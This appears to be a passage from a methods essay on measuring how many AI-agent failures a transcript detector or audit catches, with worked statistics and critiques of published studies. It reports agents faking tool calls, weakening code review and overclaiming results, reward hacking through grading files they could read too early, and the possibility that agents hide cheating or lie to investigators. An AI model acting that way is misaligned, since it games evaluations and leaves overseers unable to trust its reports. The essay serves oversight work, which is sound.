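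Finally, the analysts could have lied. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators saw no lies but aren't confident they would have noticed them. A model from another company would have been more reassuring, at least for checking the most important findings, although it might share some of the same blind spots.

The most convincing checks used known answers. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so an agent wrote a program to estimate the times from clues such as the output of clock commands. The investigators hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and had the program estimate it. The median error was 12 seconds, and the largest was about nine hours. They point out that this test favours the program, because known times tend to lie close together. They also got the true times of 20 actions from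 OpenAI, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

People could have checked each of the twelve searches in a similar way, by reading 100 random sections in which the search had found nothing and looking for that one behaviour. If they found no examples, the rule of three would have shown with 95% confidence that the search had missed the behaviour in at most 3% of such sections. That limit is too loose for rare events such as warnings to humans, but it would have been useful for searches for common behaviour.

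Wijk and colleagues think that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that nobody could have done the investigation in six days without the agents. They are less confident in their findings than they would be for a simpler incident that people could examine by hand.

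## Reporting a detection result and checking someone else's

Wijk and colleagues presented their count of faked tool calls as a minimum, and a search whose recall nobody has measured can't support a stronger claim than that. The table gives the strongest sentence that each kind of evidence supports for the archive of 10,000 transcripts:

| Evidence | Strongest sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| Reviewed flags only | "The archive contains at least 150 failures, and 50% of the detector's flags are correct." |
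| Known failures | "The detector flagged 42 of the 46 failures that people had already noticed." |
| Planted failures | "The detector flagged 90 of 100 planted failures, of which 85 were conspicuous." |
| A random sample of 1,000 transcripts, read in full | "Recall is 75% (95% interval 51% to 91%) on failures that readers can recognise." |
| Reviewed flags and a random sample of 500 unflagged transcripts | "The detector missed 12 to 169 failures, so its recall is 47% to 93% (95% interval)." |
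| Overlap between two detectors | "The archive contains at least 175 failures, so this detector's recall is at most 86%." |

Only the two random samples support an estimate of recall on the whole archive. OpenAI's statement that its detector flagged everything employees had reported is about known failures. For planted and provoked failures, METR warns in *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) that agents instructed to misbehave often do so obviously, and that agents could sometimes misbehave more subtly.

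The overlap between the detectors gives a recall of about 75% by the Lincoln-Petersen or Chapman estimator, but this estimate holds only if the two detectors' misses are unrelated. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) used two automated judges to score model responses and checked only one of them against human labels, so it rightly describes the agreement between the judges as corroborating evidence, not independent human validation.

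### Agreement instead of recall

A detector's agreement with labels from another model shouldn't be called "recall." Medicine has the same problem, because sometimes a new test can only be compared with an older test that makes mistakes. The US Food and Drug Administration's nonbinding *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) reserves "sensitivity," the medical term for recall, for comparisons with a reference standard, the best available method of establishing who has the condition. Without one, researchers do the same arithmetic but call the results positive percent agreement and negative percent agreement.

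In the archive, the reference model listed 258 transcripts, and the detector flagged about 121 of them. The owner should report a positive percent agreement of 47% (121/258) and a negative percent agreement of 98% (9,563/9,742). Positive agreement changes with the direction of the comparison, since the reference model listed only 40% of the detector's flags (121/300). The FDA therefore asks researchers to state which calculation they did.

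Human labels can count as a reference standard. The FDA accepts a standard constructed by an expert panel, as long as the panel worked independently of the new test's results. Two people who read transcripts without seeing the detector's flags seem to meet that condition, so the owner can report recall against their labels. People who only corrected the detector's list would not meet it.

The FDA also discourages reporting overall agreement by itself. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), a panel of language models looked for faulty items in a grammar test. The panel agreed with the human labels on 94.9% of items, about as often as a panel that never flagged anything would have, but it caught only 11% of the faulty items.

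*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used an LLM judge to help decide whether citations were real. The whole process agreed with blind human labels 96% of the time, but that result couldn't rule out a judge that always answered "real". To address this, the paper added a second sample with many more fabrications, which gave a recall of 78% (67% to 86%) on 73 fabricated citations. Results were worst for citations that an earlier program had passed as real and the judge never examined, where only 12 of 20 verdicts were correct.

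The FDA also suggests calculating the rates twice when some results are unclear, once counting them as positive and once as negative. It warns against calculating sensitivity after rechecking only the cases where the two methods disagree.

### What a report should state

A reader needs the following information to judge a detection result:

- which transcripts were in scope, how many the owner left out, and why
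- whether the unit is a transcript, a step or a distinct failure, and the written definition of a failure
- the rule for deciding when a flag has found a failure
- who labelled the transcripts, whether they saw the flags, how well they agreed and who settled disagreements
- how the owner drew each sample, how many failures and clean transcripts it contained, and whether anyone had used it to tune the detector
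- the threshold, and the treatment of refusals, invalid answers and "cannot tell"
- recall and the false-positive rate, both as fractions and as percentages, with intervals
- the exact model, prompt and settings, including any second model that rejects flags
- the date or event after which the figures no longer apply

Tuning is easy to overlook. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) counts even glancing at disagreements and adjusting the prompt as tuning.

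If the owner has corrected for a model's errors, for instance with Rogan and Gladen's formula, the intervals have to include the uncertainty about the model's error rates as well as the uncertainty from the transcripts it labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) observes that evaluations typically give only a point estimate.

If several steps lead to a verdict, the owner should measure the accuracy of the final verdict. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) does this because most of a judge's separate decisions could be right while the way they are combined is wrong.

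A report on the archive could read as follows, with invented details where the earlier examples gave none:

> This report covers all 10,000 transcripts from September, including runs that crashed. The unit is the transcript. A failure is any event that meets version 3 of the codebook, and the detector has found it if the explanation of a flag describes it. The detector uses prompt 7 on a fixed version of one model, with a threshold of 5 out of 10. It returned a valid answer for every transcript and flagged 300. Staff read all 300 and confirmed failures in 150 (50%). Two people also read a random 1,000 transcripts in full without seeing the flags (kappa 0.72), and a third settled disagreements. Nobody had used these transcripts for tuning. The readers found failures in 20, and the detector had flagged 15 of these, a recall of 75% (95% interval 51% to 91%). It had also flagged 15 of 974 clean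 transcripts, a false-positive rate of 1.5% (0.9% to 2.5%). The readers could not decide about the other 6 transcripts, of which the detector had flagged 2. Measured recall is between 63% and 77%, depending on which of these contain failures. The sample contained no deleted databases, so recall on them is unknown. These figures apply until the detector, the monitored agent or the mix of tasks changes, and until the end of December at the latest.

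The owner can shorten this to "the detector catches roughly three quarters of failures, though it could be as few as half", but "75% recall" would leave out the uncertainty.

### When a measurement expires

A detector's recall and precision can change even if nobody modifies the detector. In the archive, it flags 95% of the 80 conspicuous failures and 62% of the 120 quiet ones. Suppose engineers repair a broken tool, which prevents 60 of the conspicuous failures. The detector now catches 19 of the remaining 20 conspicuous failures and 74 of the 120 quiet ones, so its recall falls from 75% to 66%. If it still raises 150 false alarms, its precision falls from 50% to 38%.

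A new version of the monitored agent can have a similar effect, because it may fail in different ways or describe its failures differently. The owner then needs to label a new random sample. If the detector's model or prompt changes instead, the owner can rerun the detector on the old labelled sample without labelling anything new, as long as nobody has tuned the detector on that sample.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends keeping the judge's model version fixed, rerunning all validation tests before releasing any update, and recalibrating periodically, for example every quarter. Quarterly checks seem reasonable for the archive too, but a known change in the agent or its tasks is a better reason to repeat the measurement than the passage of time.

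### Checking the study of 8,600 coding sessions

Transluce's August 2026 study reported rates of 1.9% for severe attempts to weaken review and 1.8% for severe overclaiming, using Claude Opus 5 as the judge and GPT-5.6 Sol as the sceptical second model. The researchers published both sets of instructions in full, so readers can see what the judge had to look for.

It is less clear which sessions the 1.9% covers. The researchers give it in one place as a share of the public sessions and in another as a share of all 8,600, which also include Transluce's own traffic. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened review, possibly because that user's projects had explicit rules about code review. Without this user, the rate might be closer to 1%. A confidence interval that treated the sessions as independent would be much too narrow.

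The researchers' spot checks and small hand-labelled set helped them improve the instructions, but they published neither recall nor precision for the finished judge.

Without these figures, the direction of the error is uncertain. The true rate is

true rate = share flagged × precision / recall

so it is higher than the published rate if precision exceeds recall, and lower if recall exceeds precision. With a precision of 90% and a recall of 60%, a published 1.9% would mean a true rate of about 2.9%. With the two values swapped, it would mean about 1.3%.

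Precision is probably higher than recall, because the researchers mainly tried to avoid false alarms, and the instructions require strong evidence of severity and treat anything unknown as not severe. They found lies by omission harder to catch than active misbehaviour, because the judge has to check the entire transcript to confirm that an agent never did something. They also couldn't always tell from a transcript how much a skipped test mattered.

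Some errors could instead have raised the measured rates. A few users appeared to accept an agent's shortcuts without saying so, and the judge may have counted these as misconduct. But the true rates, by Transluce's own definition, are still more likely to be above 2% than below it. Reading a random 300 of the sessions not flagged as severe would have been a useful check. If none had been severe, the rule of three would have put an upper bound of about 3% on the true rate.

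The study also breaks the rates down by model, with a warning that the models worked on different, non-random sets of sessions. Even on the same tasks, the judge might have made more mistakes about one model than another. Arawjo shows how such errors can create a false finding. Six language models scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their average scores agreed fairly well with those of trained human raters (kappa 0.66). A statistical test on the models' scores found a difference between topics that would arise by chance only about 2 times in 10,000, but the human scores showed no significant difference. The models had scored essays on one topic too high and on another too low. Prediction-powered inference, with 30 human-scored essays per topic, removed the false finding.

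### Checking the Occamy-1.0 audit

Occamy-1.0 is a model for office tasks such as updating customer records and completing finance workflows. In *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026), the Accio Team reports an audit of 4,352 trajectories (transcripts of agents' runs) for reward hacking. It confirmed four cases, all from repeated runs of the same task. Each step of the audit could have missed others:

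| Step | What could get past it |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules look for known kinds of manipulation and for odd signs, such as a high reward for little work | A new trick, or cheating in a long run that otherwise looks normal |
| A reviewer reads each trajectory in context, and a second reviewer checks any suspected case | Anything the first reviewer considers clean, because it gets no second review |
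| Auditors compare high-risk cases with the record of tool calls and the evidence from grading | Cases that earlier reviewers wrongly rated as low risk, and real cases with gaps in the evidence |
| The team uses confirmed cases to update the fixed rules | Kinds of cheating that the audit has never confirmed |

The first reviewer was probably a language model, since the team leaves cases with missing evidence for human review. The audit confirms a case only if a specific action can be linked to manipulation of the evaluation. The four cases are therefore very likely real, but the number is a minimum. The team doesn't report how many cases it left as "unknown", so readers can't work out how much higher the total could be.

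The Accio Team infers from the four cases that reward hacking at this model size came mainly from defects in tasks and grading, not from strategic deception by the model. The claim about defects is plausible, since the team describes several, including grading files that agents could read too early and reference answers that agents could find on public websites. The evidence against strategic deception is much weaker. Four runs of one task are closer to one independent observation than to four, and an agent that deliberately hid its cheating would be the least likely to leave the clear evidence that the audit requires.

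The team could have estimated how many cases the audit missed by having people read a random sample of the other 4,348 trajectories. If they read 300 and found no reward hacking, the audit could still have missed about 40 cases, so its recall could be as low as 9%. To show with 95% confidence that the audit had found at least half of all cases, they would have to read about 1,960 trajectories and find none.

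### How much measurement is enough

Few organisations would pay people to read 1,960 long transcripts to check an audit that found four cases. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the burden of proof should depend on the purpose. A few confirmed incidents may be enough to show that an agent does something dangerous. A study of whether a behaviour makes agents fail needs reasonable estimates of both error rates, because either kind of error can bias the result.

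Kirgis and colleagues also discuss two objections to checking transcripts with language models. The first is that someone must then evaluate the model that does the checking, and so on without end. The second is that a strong model may have to read transcripts of a million tokens several times while people refine its instructions, which is expensive, so an evaluator with a fixed budget might learn more by running extra tests. They reply that looking for a specific behaviour is far easier than carrying out a long task, so even an unreliable agent can be a competent judge, and that reading a few transcripts closely is worth more than additional runs.

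This reply is convincing for narrow questions with visible answers, such as whether an agent opened a file of test answers. It is less convincing for omissions, which Transluce had difficulty with. It also doesn't show how many failures a judge misses. In practice, people can stop the regress by labelling a random sample themselves.

The number of transcripts to read should depend on what the archive's owner will do with the result. If the owner uses the detector only to supplement customer complaints, it's useful whether its recall is 51% or 91%, because it finds failures that customers never report. Reading 5,000 transcripts instead of 1,000 would take another 4,000 hours and narrow the interval to 65% to 83%, but the owner would keep the detector either way. If the owner wants to remove the manager's approval for large refunds and rely on the detector to catch the mistakes, the difference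 between 51% and 91% matters a great deal.

Recall is hardest to measure for rare, severe failures because random samples contain so few of them. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition in a study, which can work for essay scores. But 30 random transcripts from the archive have a 55% chance of containing no failures, and even 1,000 would contain only about one serious failure.

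Reading more random transcripts is a laborious way to measure recall on serious failures. A program that lists every deleted database would take far less work and let the owner measure recall on that kind of failure directly. Where no program can check the outcome, stratified sampling and planted failures can provide some evidence. If the owner has none of these, the report should list recall on serious failures as "unknown", and it would be reckless to remove another safeguard because recall on ordinary failures looks good.
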